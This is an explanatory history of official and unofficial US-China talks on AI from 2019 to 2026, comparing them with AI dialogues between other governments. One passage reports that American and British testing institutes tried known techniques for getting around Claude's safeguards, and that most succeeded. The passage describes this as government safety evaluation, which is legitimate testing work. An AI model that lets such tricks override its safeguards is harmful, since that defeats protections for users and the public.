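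The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, started with short hypothetical cases, such as an AI-enabled weapon that fires by accident, and soon added some about nuclear use. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. When the teams met in person, she put Americans and Chinese on the same side. Sometimes the Chinese team wrote the scenarios, and each team's choice of cases taught the other something about its fears. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, remembered that almost everyone kept coming back to the need for a human in the loop.

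The two teams published nothing for the first few years. In April 2024 Brookings reported that they agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, including the duties to distinguish fighters from civilians and to keep harm to civilians in proportion to the military gain. They also agreed that humans should oversee such weapons, and that humans must control, and answer for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

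Progress on definitions was slower. The two teams published their parallel glossaries in August 2024. Xiao said they were encouraged that the five nuclear powers on the UN Security Council had needed about ten years to agree on a glossary of nuclear terms. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who worked on the AI terms, thought the differences were as instructive as the agreements. When the teams discussed "meaningful human control", they learned how each country's military traditions and view of the technology affected how it understood the phrase.

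Beyond differences in vocabulary, Hass, who moderated the discussion, had noticed that the Chinese participants were more doubtful that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would come soon or at all. AGI is AI that equals or surpasses human thinking in general. Dong replied that Chinese companies and researchers mostly work on practical applications. The difference over AGI later caused trouble when officials met.

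It is hard to tell how much of this work reached the two governments. Edelman told Brookings in 2026 that people in government have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or "50-page studies", so they depend on outsiders to prepare ideas. He did not name anything that either government had taken from the talks. People did move between government and the talks, however. Colin Kahl, who led the American team by 2024, had been the Pentagon's head of policy under Biden. Brookings and Tsinghua were also not the only channel. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that in May 2024 Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, was on his way to a separate unofficial dialogue in Thailand.

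### The agreement at Woodside

On 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI at their summit in Woodside, California. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* lists AI as one of the summit's three main subjects, along with military contacts and the fentanyl trade.

AI became an urgent subject after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by the following autumn the US and Chinese governments were both writing rules for it. In October 2023, China published a Global AI Governance Initiative and Biden signed an executive order on AI. At the start of November, two weeks before the Woodside meeting, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the United States and China were among 28 countries that signed a declaration on the risks.

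The two countries were also in conflict over AI. In October 2022 the United States had stopped sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, produced slower versions for Chinese customers, and in October 2023 the US government restricted those too. This was less than a month before the summit, so Chinese officials had a new grievance to raise in any talks on AI.

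The timing of the dialogue had more to do with US-China relations in general than with AI. After the balloon incident of February 2023, each government spent much of the year trying to stop the relationship from getting worse, and both wanted the November summit to show that they had succeeded. An AI dialogue suited this purpose because it was new and required no concession from either leader, unlike a change to the chip rules or to policy on Taiwan. ChatGPT and Bletchley explain why the leaders discussed AI, but without the effort to repair relations, they would probably not have held a summit.

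Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, believed Xi and Wang Yi were sincere. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a *Los Angeles Times* report, he recalls that they seemed convinced the two countries had to cooperate in some form. But he thought they were much less worried than the Americans and expected the process to take a long time.

The two governments also described the agreement differently. The United States said government experts would meet to address the risks of advanced AI systems, while China announced a dialogue on AI without limiting it to advanced systems. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the Chinese Foreign Ministry said before the Geneva meeting that both sides had agreed on an agenda of the technology's risks, global governance and "other issues of respective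 concern". The last item was broad enough to include export controls.

The first meeting took 181 days to arrange. Martina and Hunnicutt reported for Reuters, in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, that Wang and Sullivan discussed it in Bangkok in January 2024 and that Wang and Secretary of State Antony Blinken settled it in Beijing in April. The Americans used some of the time to consult their allies. The two governments apparently still had not agreed on the meeting's purpose when it took place.

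### Seven hours in Geneva

The two delegations, each with about nine officials, talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024.

Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, the head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. All three were middle-ranking officials who could present their governments' positions but had little power to change them.

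Before the talks, American officials told reporters to expect no agreement or joint statement. Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024) reported that they wanted to compare views on the technical risks of advanced AI, explain what each country was doing at home and discuss international rules. They ruled out joint research and said that American technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation". They also planned to complain about China's use of AI. An official told the South China Morning Post (2024) that China was deploying it in civilian, military and security work in ways that undermined the security of the United States and its allies.

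China wanted recognition as a country that helps write the rules, preferably at the United Nations, where developing countries have a large majority. It also wanted to protest the chip controls. The table compares the two governments' published accounts, using the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) for the American one and Geopolitechs' translation for the Chinese one.

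| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The talks were | "candid and constructive" | in-depth, professional and constructive |
| AI should be | safe, secure and trustworthy | beneficial, safe and fair |
| Global rules | keep building consensus | a widely accepted framework, with the UN in the lead |
| Complaint | misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US restrictions and pressure on China's AI |
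| Next | keep lines of communication open | carry out what the leaders agreed in San Francisco |

Neither government mentioned nuclear weapons, loss of control or any other specific danger, but The Japan Times reported that both delegations had stressed their wish to prevent a nuclear war started by a computer. Sullivan (2026) writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the meeting had no significant results, but that the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work.

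Four people who attended gave the *Los Angeles Times* a gloomier account in 2026. They said the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls. The high hopes are hard to reconcile with what officials told reporters at the time, though governments often play down their hopes in public.

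### Did experts meet diplomats?

American analysts usually blame the makeup of the two delegations. Singer (2026) says in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander agree about the mismatch and add that the meeting focused on military uses of AI.

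The published delegation lists support only part of this. Besides the Foreign Ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, China sent officials from its science ministry, its industry ministry, its main economic planning body and the Cyberspace Administration, which had written the country's binding rules on generative AI. No American agency had comparable powers. Neither government listed its defence ministry, so a mainly military discussion is unlikely.

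The American leaders were not engineers either. Chhabra had trained as a lawyer and Center as a historian, and they had made their careers in national security policy. Asia Society's view that both sides sent generalists is therefore more accurate, at least for the people in charge. The Commerce Department, which also took part, housed the new American AI Safety Institute but ran the export controls too.

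Chhabra and Center, who led the US side, worked on technology policy towards every country, whereas Yang, who led the Chinese side, handled relations with the United States. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, a commentary from the summer of 2024, treats this as the main difference between the two sides. It argues that for the Chinese leadership, the talks were about US-China relations first and AI second, and that it would not leave them to technical experts or company executives. The commentary also notes that agencies that govern AI took part, but says regulators needed more chances to meet their counterparts.

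Many Chinese experts thought the dangers the Americans described were distant and abstract, while export controls were already hurting Chinese companies. The Chinese side saw the meeting this way too, so the controls were bound to come up. Some experts suspected that talk of safety was a way to keep China in second place. Sullivan met the same suspicion, and says Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

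The Chinese delegation also had an argument that the American diagnosis omits. The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) notes that the United States partly justified its chip controls by what China might do with AI. If fear of misuse is a reason to withhold chips, a meeting about misuse is a reasonable place to object to the controls. The American delegation wanted to discuss the misuse but not the controls.

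It is less certain whether the Chinese came to get the controls lifted. The Foreign Ministry's account records a protest but no proposal. Singer writes that a "chips for safety" deal, meaning looser controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, was rejected in 2024, but he does not say who proposed it or whether anyone proposed it in Geneva. A delegation led by Yang could hardly have expected to change a policy that the Americans had publicly refused to discuss. It may have mainly wanted to put its objection on record, as the Americans did with theirs.

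The two sides did disagree about risk, but people who dealt with the Chinese side explain the disagreement differently. Sullivan thinks Chinese officials found loss of control abstract because China was focused on using AI in industry, much as Dong had said of Chinese companies. Daniel Remler, who ran AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that they were so uninterested in AGI or so unaware of its dangers. He thinks China was behind because it lacked computing power, and that its technologists knew American work well. Either way, more scientists in the Chinese delegation would not have changed its instructions. The two sides' different expectations, which Hass complained about, explain the outcome better than the participants' professions do.

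### How people received the meeting

China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) noted a month after the meeting that it had produced no decisions, as expected, and that both governments had expressed satisfaction with it.

American and other Western coverage was cooler. The Associated Press put the two complaints in the headline of Keaten and Chan's report, *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. *Are U.S.-China Talks Accomplishing Anything?* (2024), another American article, noted that the two countries had also held climate talks on 8 and 9 May, making two meetings in one week after years in which such meetings were rare. According to the Project Syndicate commentary, the Geneva talks had made it "painfully clear" that no grand bargain was near.

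Chinese state media praised the dialogue and blamed Washington for its limits. Observers quoted in Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* called China's attitude responsible and said that America's "obsession" with competition in AI was hindering cooperation. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024), published in the state newspaper China Daily, quoted friendlier experts, who saw the dialogue as a new platform for the two countries to learn from each other's rules.

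Chinese scholars were hopeful too, and more specific about what was missing. In *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, Xu and Sun (2024) considered the meeting a crucial step but wanted much more collaboration because commercial and military uses of AI were growing so fast. Sun worked at the Tsinghua centre that ran the unofficial talks. None of these Chinese writers described a clash between experts and diplomats, but they did not attend the meeting, and state media had no reason to embarrass the delegation. The harshest accounts are American and mostly date from 2026, when the writers were arguing about how to run the next dialogue.

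A week after the Geneva meeting, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that nobody could fully separate talks on AI from the rest of the US-China relationship, and that their success would depend on the overall state of that relationship.

### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Each government included this in its own account of the meeting, but they signed no document.

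The United States had adopted the principle of human control over the use of nuclear weapons for its own arsenal in 2022, and in the spring of 2024 the State Department was publicly urging China and Russia to match it. Sullivan says the statement took more than a year to negotiate, although few people would argue for letting a machine start a nuclear war. Chinese officials generally distrusted American proposals for reducing risk. Agreeing would also set China apart from Russia, its closest partner, which had opposed similar language in international bodies.

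Sullivan's account is compatible with MacCarthy and Schonander's view that the policy itself was never up for negotiation. China may never have intended to let a computer make nuclear launch decisions, yet still have hesitated for a year to say so alongside the United States.

Several people have credited the Lima agreement to official or unofficial talks. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the agreement the most significant advance to follow from the official dialogue, but considers the dialogue's other results modest. Kahl said he was proud that the presidents had endorsed a principle the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had already agreed on. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation paid for much of the teams' work, credited the glossary.

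If the negotiation lasted more than a year, the Geneva meeting cannot have started it. The Lima meeting came a year and a day after the Woodside summit, so the negotiation would have begun by the time of Woodside, six months before Geneva and nine months before the glossaries appeared. Geneva may still have helped, since nuclear war was one of the few dangers that both delegations took seriously, and the White House's account of Lima mentioned the dialogue. But Sullivan, who knew the negotiation best, doesn't say that Geneva produced the wording.

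The unofficial talks are somewhat more likely to have contributed, because they had been under way since 2019. The United States already had the policy, so it cannot have come from the talks, but they could have helped Chinese officials see that the American proposal was serious and that Chinese experts had no objection to it. Nobody has published a document showing that this happened, and Kahl and Forrest had an interest in believing that it did.

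The two presidents' statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Some later descriptions are broader. The *Los Angeles Times*, for example, wrote that the two countries had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Under the statement, AI could still sort signals from early-warning satellites, choose targets or recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide might have little to go on except the software's output. The presidents also did not define "human control", although the unofficial teams had found that Americans and Chinese understood such phrases differently.

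Neither country can check that the other is keeping its word. Inspectors can count missiles, but Sullivan points out that it is much harder to count algorithms and work out what a given algorithm can do. Inspecting the software would also expose how a country launches its weapons, which no nuclear power is likely to allow. The statement did not set up inspections, exchanges of information or further talks on the subject. Sullivan values it mainly as a precedent, "a breaking of the seal" that showed the two governments could agree on something about AI.

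### Why no second round followed

For a while a second round seemed likely. According to the Chinese readout from Geneva, both sides renewed their commitment to what the leaders had agreed in San Francisco, and Geopolitechs saw this at the time as a sign that they would meet again. China announced another round in late August 2024, after Sullivan visited Beijing.

China had by then suspended the nuclear arms talks over Taiwan, but the dispute does not seem to have stopped the AI dialogue. China had kept the two sets of talks separate from the start. The Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* reports that on 15 May, the day after the Geneva meeting, the senior US arms control official Bonnie Jenkins told the Senate that China had declined another nuclear meeting and had given no substantive answer to American proposals. These included notice of missile launches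 and a crisis hotline. China's August announcement on AI came about six weeks after it suspended the nuclear talks.

Neither government has publicly explained why the second round never took place. The most likely reason is the American election. When Sullivan visited Beijing, the vote was about ten weeks away and Biden was no longer a candidate. Chinese officials had been in less of a hurry than the Americans from the start, and they had little reason to spend effort on a team that was about to leave. They had even less reason after Donald Trump won on 5 November. The dialogue also had no standing body whose staff could have set a date without new instructions from senior officials.

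Export controls may have contributed. The Biden administration tightened them again in December 2024, when it restricted the fast memory that AI chips need, and in January 2025 it announced limits on chip sales to most of the world. By then, though, hardly any time was left for a meeting.

During the transition, Sullivan urged Trump's incoming advisers to continue the dialogue. He found they favoured a much more hands-off approach to AI and "didn't seem particularly interested". Trump took office on 20 January 2025, and the official talks stopped until 2026. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams met again in Munich that February, and by June 2026 they had held 14 rounds, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

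## Talks on AI security between other pairs of governments, 2023 to 2026

Official US-China talks on AI stopped in January 2025. On 20 May 2025, a British delegation held an AI dialogue in Beijing with officials from much the same Chinese ministries that had been represented at the US-China talks in Geneva. By then, American and British government scientists had jointly tested two new models, and China and Russia had compared their views on military AI. Some of these governments trust each other far more than Washington and Beijing do, so comparing their talks helps to show how much of the US-China delay came from rivalry and how much from the ordinary work of setting up talks.

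### The American and British testing institutes

At the time of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the American and British governments each announced an AI safety institute, a public body that would test frontier models, and said the two institutes would work together. On 1 April 2024 Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intent without the force of a treaty. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) calls the memorandum a "more detailed basis" for the partnership.

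In UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), Donelan lists joint activities, starting with a shared approach to evaluating models. Two laboratories can get different results from the same model if, for instance, one allows ten attempts at a task and the other allows one, or if only one gives the model software tools. Neither can rely on the other's findings unless they use the same methods. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* adds exchanges of information and expert staff. The institutes also planned at least one joint test on a publicly available model.

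They soon began testing models before their public release, starting with a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the autumn of 2024 and then OpenAI's o1. They measured how much each model could help with biological research, hacking and software development. With Claude they also tried known tricks for getting around its safeguards, and most worked. Both companies gave access voluntarily.

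Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February and would no longer deal with bias or free speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, told it to evaluate foreign rivals' systems as well as American ones, and to guard American companies against burdensome regulation abroad. Guarding those companies could bring it into conflict with its British partner if Britain decided to regulate frontier models.

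Both bodies continued testing under their new names. During 2025 they looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and the companies fixed faults that the two bodies found. That September the two governments signed a broad technology deal in which they again promised staff exchanges and common methods of measurement. In December the United States suspended the deal because of trade disputes, including one over British food standards. Cooperation between close allies can evidently become tied to other disputes, as American analysts fear in talks with China, though the 2024 memorandum was separate from the suspended deal.

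Britain made similar agreements with Canada in May 2024, before the Canadian institute had opened, and with Singapore that November. The same month, nine countries and the European Union formed a network of safety institutes at a meeting in San Francisco. China was not a member. A year later the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

### Partners who hold formal dialogues

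Other friendly governments have preferred regular meetings of officials. The United States and Singapore launched a dialogue on critical and emerging technology in Washington on 12 October 2023 and held its first session that day. According to the White House's *Upgrading the U.S.-Singapore Strategic Technology Partnership* (2023), Jake Sullivan and Seth Center led the American side. Singapore sent its foreign minister and Josephine Teo, its minister for communications and information.

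AI was one of six subjects at the second session, on 31 July 2024. The AI work that Singapore's Foreign Ministry (2024) describes is technical. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Singaporean counterpart were matching their guidelines on AI risk, so that a company could see which steps under one set also satisfied the other. In the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Singapore working with US to standardise AI risk frameworks*, Teo explained that businesses would then not have to start from scratch in each country. The dialogue also has a standing AI Governance Group, which Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information mentions in a statement of shared principles. OpenGov Asia reported that a third session would take place in the United States in 2025, but it is unclear whether it did.

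Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi and French President Emmanuel Macron agreed on a high-level AI dialogue at a summit on 1 April 2026. Its first meeting was in Paris on 19 June, 79 days later. The leaders' statement put AI safety first. According to a summary by Japan's Foreign Ministry (2026), the leaders wanted deeper cooperation against safety and security risks from AI models, and recognised that military AI brings problems as well as greater precision.

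The officials who met in June had a different emphasis. According to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *1st Japan-France High-Level Dialogue on AI* (2026), their agenda covered national AI capabilities, cooperation with developing countries, and the use of AI in security and in technology with both civilian and military uses. They also discussed how each country could keep AI running without relying on other countries. Companies including SoftBank, Sakana AI and Scaleway joined a second session. Japan's Defence Ministry and France's defence and security secretariat took part, so this was a security dialogue in one sense, but much of it concerned dependence on foreign suppliers, and the published account contains little about dangerous models.

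### Britain and China

*How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) urged Britain's foreign secretary, David Lammy, to raise AI safety on his October 2024 visit to Beijing, calling it one of the few subjects on which the two countries could still cooperate. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025), Lammy and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed in London on 13 February 2025 to work together more on AI, energy, technology and climate change. The AI dialogue followed 96 days later.

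The Chinese chairman, Sun Xiaobo, ran the Foreign Ministry's arms control department. His British counterpart, Chris Jones, was the Foreign Office's director for international science and technology. The main change from the Geneva talks was that China's chairman was an official responsible for international rules on weapons instead of a specialist in relations with the United States. This fits the view that China had treated the Geneva talks mainly as part of US-China relations.

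The talks between China and the UK had little substance. China's Foreign Ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the two sides discussed the opportunities and challenges of AI and each country's policies. They agreed to promote the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 United Nations agreement that covers AI governance, and to help developing countries build up their abilities, both of which are Chinese priorities. The ministry mentions no particular danger, joint testing or complaint by either side, though a British account might have stressed other things. The British technology department, which houses the AI Security Institute, took part, but the published list of participants does not name the institute.

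It is uncertain whether the two governments have met again. MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026) dates a meeting in Beijing to Wednesday 20 May 2026. The weekday supports that year, since 20 May 2025 was a Tuesday. But the day of the month, the two chairmen and the ministries are all the same as in 2025. The notice also gives Sun only his old title, although the Foreign Ministry's report *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025) shows that he was its "Coordinator for AI Affairs" by October 2025. It seems more likely that an old statement was given a new date than that the governments met again exactly a year later. On 2 June 2026 Lammy's successor, Yvette Cooper, told Wang that Britain was willing to expand cooperation on AI, according to CGTN (2026).

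### France, the European Union and Singapore

France and China have no regular official dialogue on AI, but Macron and Xi issued a declaration on it in Paris on 6 May 2024, eight days before the Geneva meeting. According to Global Times' *China, France release joint declaration on AI governance, agreeing to work closer* (2024), they promised to address the risks of AI, protect personal data and the rights of people whose work AI systems use, and rely on the United Nations for international cooperation. Each country also agreed to support a coming AI conference or invited the other to one.

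In July 2025 a Chinese vice foreign minister met Anne Bouverot, Macron's AI envoy, when she came to Shanghai for a conference, according to China's Foreign Ministry (2025). That December Macron and Xi recalled the declaration in another joint statement (2025), this one on global governance, but did not set up an AI dialogue. By contrast, a climate working group that built on their December statement on the environment met in Beijing on 20 May 2026, according to France's Foreign Ministry's *France-China Working Group on Addressing Climate and Environmental Challenges* (2026). France and China can turn a declaration into a regular meeting within six months, so the lack of one on AI probably has more to do with their priorities than with procedure.

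The European Union discussed AI with China in an existing forum, the High-level Digital Dialogue, which met for the second time in September 2023. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, and Chinese Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing chaired the meeting. Press Club Brussels' *Commission and China hold second High-level Digital Dialogue* lists AI alongside subjects such as data flows and product safety. According to the Italian news agency ANSA (2023), Jourová spoke of AI's "extreme risks" and wanted China to help design international rules, but she also raised a UN report on the use of AI against human rights in Xinjiang.

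AI no longer appears in the EU diplomatic service's account of the July 2025 summit, *25th EU-China summit* (EEAS, 2025). The digital part consists of complaints about access to the Chinese market, unclear data rules and hacking. China's later offer of "policy communication and practical cooperation" on AI, in a text on the website of the Beijing municipal government (2025), is only a promise.

Singapore holds talks with both China and the United States, but on different subjects. Its prime minister and China's premier agreed on a digital policy dialogue in April 2023, and officials first met in Beijing on 27 June 2024. *Singapore and China advance cooperation at inaugural Singapore China Digital Policy Dialogue* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, lists AI governance among the topics of that meeting. At the second meeting, in Chongqing on 28 September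 2025, officials mostly discussed the movement of commercial data and digital trade documents. AI came up mainly as a way to make logistics and trade cheaper, according to the ministry's *Singapore and China deepen exchange in digital economy* (2025). Singapore had been working with the United States on how to assess AI risk.

### Military AI

Chinese and Russian officials met in Beijing in early February 2024, three months before the Geneva meeting. The Russian Foreign Ministry said they discussed the military use of AI, compared the two countries' doctrines and agreed to coordinate more closely in the UN-backed expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the South China Morning Post's *Russia and China compare notes on 'military use of artificial intelligence'*. China's statement listed outer space, biosecurity and AI as the subjects but did not mention military use, as The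 Decoder, a German technology news site, noted. China may have wanted less attention for such talks with Russia while it was arranging the Geneva meeting, but it has not said so.

Russia and China discussed military uses of AI again on 20 November 2025, in Moscow. Konstantin Vorontsov and Li Chijiang, deputy heads of their foreign ministries' arms control departments, led the delegations. TASS's *Russia, China hold consultations on military applications of AI* again reports agreement and plans to cooperate in the expert group. In May 2026 diplomats from the two countries discussed AI's effect on cybersecurity during separate talks on information security, according to China's Foreign Ministry (2026).

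China and Russia seem to use these meetings to prepare common positions for larger negotiations. The published accounts do not describe any way to report accidents or to prevent either side's forces from misreading the other's. Their coordination has limits, since Xi joined Biden in the Lima statement nine months after the Beijing talks.

For military rivals, what happens after an accident is more relevant. India and Pakistan have telephone links, a 2005 agreement to announce ballistic missile tests in advance, and a 2007 agreement to report accidents with nuclear weapons. None of these was designed with AI in mind. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, killing no one. India publicly admitted this two days later, and Pakistan complained that it had not been warned immediately. The 2005 agreement did not apply because the launch was not a test and the missile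 was not ballistic. India blamed human error, but an accident caused by a fault in an autonomous weapon could fall outside the agreements in the same way.

The United States and Russia once had a forum that might have covered AI. Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed on a strategic stability dialogue in June 2021, and the two sides first met that July. One of the dialogue's two working groups was to discuss "capabilities and actions with strategic effects", a phrase broad enough to include AI in command systems. The United States suspended the dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, before the recent increase in AI diplomacy began.

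### Trust, agencies and speed

The table leaves out the France–China and EU–China pairs. France and China have no regular AI dialogue, and the digital dialogue between the EU and China covers AI as one subject among many.

| Governments | Agreement | First meeting or signing | In the lead | Met again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK | November 2023 (intention) | 1 April 2024 | Commerce and technology departments | Regular joint work |
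| US and Singapore | 12 October 2023 | Same day | White House and State Department; foreign and digital ministers | 31 July 2024 |
| Japan and France | 1 April 2026 | 19 June 2026 | Foreign ministries | Intended, no date given |
| UK and China | 13 February 2025 (AI cooperation in general) | 20 May 2025 | Foreign ministries | Uncertain |
| Singapore and China | April 2023 | 27 June 2024 | Digital ministry; National Data Administration | 28 September 2025 |
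| Russia and China | Not published | February 2024 | Foreign ministries | 20 November 2025 |

Partners sometimes took almost as long as rivals to start. The United States announced its intention to work with Britain on AI testing in the same month as its agreement to talk to China about AI. The memorandum with Britain followed about five months later, and the Geneva meeting with China after six. The United States and Singapore began their dialogue the day they announced it, but they must have prepared the session beforehand, so the same-day start understates how long they took. Friendly governments can keep such preparations quiet until they are ready, whereas Biden and Xi announced their talks first and left the details for later.

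Partners did get much more done after they had started. Within nine months of the signing, the American and British institutes had tested two unreleased models. One possible explanation is that agencies can work together without waiting for presidents and prime ministers. That fits the work between NIST and Singapore, which technical staff could continue between ministerial meetings. It fits the US-UK case less well, because cabinet ministers signed the memorandum and the institutes were only about five months old. The institutes' advantage was that both had the job of testing frontier models, so neither government had to search for the right counterpart.

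Singapore's dialogue with China may also have been delayed partly by the lack of a suitable agency, even though the two countries were on good terms. Their premiers agreed to the dialogue in April 2023, but China's National Data Administration did not begin work until that October. Its head chaired the first meeting eight months later, more than a year after the agreement.

Joint tests required trust as well as matching agencies. A company that shows an unreleased model to officials has to trust them with its commercial secrets, and a government that shares its results may reveal how to get around a model's safeguards. Britain and the United States already exchanged intelligence and had much less reason to fear misuse. Trust probably made such sensitive work possible for the two institutes, and their matching roles let them do it quickly. Japan and France also trusted each other, but trust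 alone did not lead to a dialogue on model risks, even though their leaders had asked for cooperation on them.

### China's other talks and the state of US-China relations

Several meetings between China and middle powers (countries with some influence over AI but far behind the United States and China) took place while US-China relations were improving. The French declaration came in the week before the Geneva talks, and Singapore's first digital dialogue with China came six weeks after them. We would expect meetings to cluster in such periods if middle powers could talk to China only when Washington did.

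US-China relations do not explain the timing of later meetings. Britain held its dialogue with China in May 2025, when the official US-China AI talks had stopped and a US-China tariff war had only just eased. Lammy and Wang had agreed to cooperate on AI that February, while Trump was raising tariffs on Chinese goods. Singapore met China again in September 2025. Britain's Labour government, which took office in July 2024, wanted better relations with Beijing, and this is a simpler explanation for the British meeting than events in Washington. The EU also has its own reasons to hesitate over talks, given its disputes with China over trade, Ukraine and human rights.

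American policy may still limit what these countries discuss with China. Britain could hardly give China the results of tests it ran jointly with the American institute, and Singapore has adapted its risk guidelines to match American ones. But neither country imposed the chip controls that China most resents, and neither is competing with China to lead in AI. That made it easier for them to meet Chinese officials, but it also left them with little to offer in return for limits on China's most advanced models.

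## How AI talks returned to the US-China agenda, January 2025 to May 2026

The United States and China held no official talks on AI in 2025, although their officials met often. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, negotiated with Chinese officials in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur (Transport Topics, *Trump, Xi May Hold 4 Meetings in 2026*, 2025), but those meetings were about trade. When the two governments dealt with AI, they mostly argued about chips and computing power, according to Geopolitechs.

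### The race and the tariff war

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The same day DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model that reasoned almost as well as the best American ones, and Trump soon called it a wake-up call for American industry. In February his vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". In July the administration published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*. China was still making proposals, but it was addressing them to the whole world. Three days after the American plan came out, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

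Officials have little reason to slow down for talks if they believe the first country to build far more capable AI will win everything. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described this reasoning in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. Even in May 2026, days before Trump went to Beijing, Mehta saw almost no support among US policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

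The tariff war was a further obstacle. In the spring of 2025 the two countries kept raising tariffs in retaliation against each other until the rates passed 100 percent, according to Lawder (2026) for Reuters. Each also restricted exports that the other's industries needed. The United States stopped sales of the H20, one of the slower chips Nvidia made for China, and China began to require licences for exports of several rare earths, metals used in motors, missiles and electronics. The United States allowed H20 sales again that summer, but in October China extended its rare earth controls and Trump threatened a further 100 percent tariff. That month Bessent called China's trade envoy, Li Chenggang, "unhinged", according to Fortune (2025).

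The American lack of interest seems to have contributed more to the gap than these disputes did. In 2023 China agreed to AI talks less than a month after the United States tightened its chip rules, and in 2025 the trade negotiators met often enough to have added AI to their agenda if their leaders had wanted them to.

### The truce at Busan

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed on a one-year truce. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China promised to stop retaliating against American chipmakers and to "effectively eliminate" its controls on rare earths. One contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford University's DigiChina, says China only suspended the controls, until November 2026. Another contributor, the technology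 analyst Paul Triolo, says each side pledged at Busan to avoid steps the other would see as a major escalation.

AI was a minor topic at the Busan meeting. The leaders counted it among the promising areas for cooperation, according to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), but they did not set up a dialogue. The truce mattered more for AI because it made further meetings possible. In November 2025, Bessent said that Trump and Xi might meet up to four times the following year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Says Trump and Xi May Meet Four Times Next Year* (2025). Trump was to visit Beijing in April and Xi was to visit Washington later, and they could also meet at summits in Shenzhen in November and Florida in December.

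With so many meetings ahead, the Trump administration avoided new quarrels over technology. In December it paused plans to punish China for Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that may have exposed the phone data of nearly every American. Officials feared sanctions would damage the trade deal, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*. The same month, Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20.

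Some Chinese experts used the calmer period to ask for AI talks. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to resume. In February, Fu Ying, who had helped start the unofficial talks in 2019, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. *China-US launch AI dialogue* records both appeals. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February delayed the Beijing visit from April to May. According to China Books Review's *Before parity*, expectations for the summit had been falling for some time when a new AI model gave it a purpose.

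### Mythos and the banks

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model to the public. The Carnegie Endowment says that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found flaws that experts had missed for decades.

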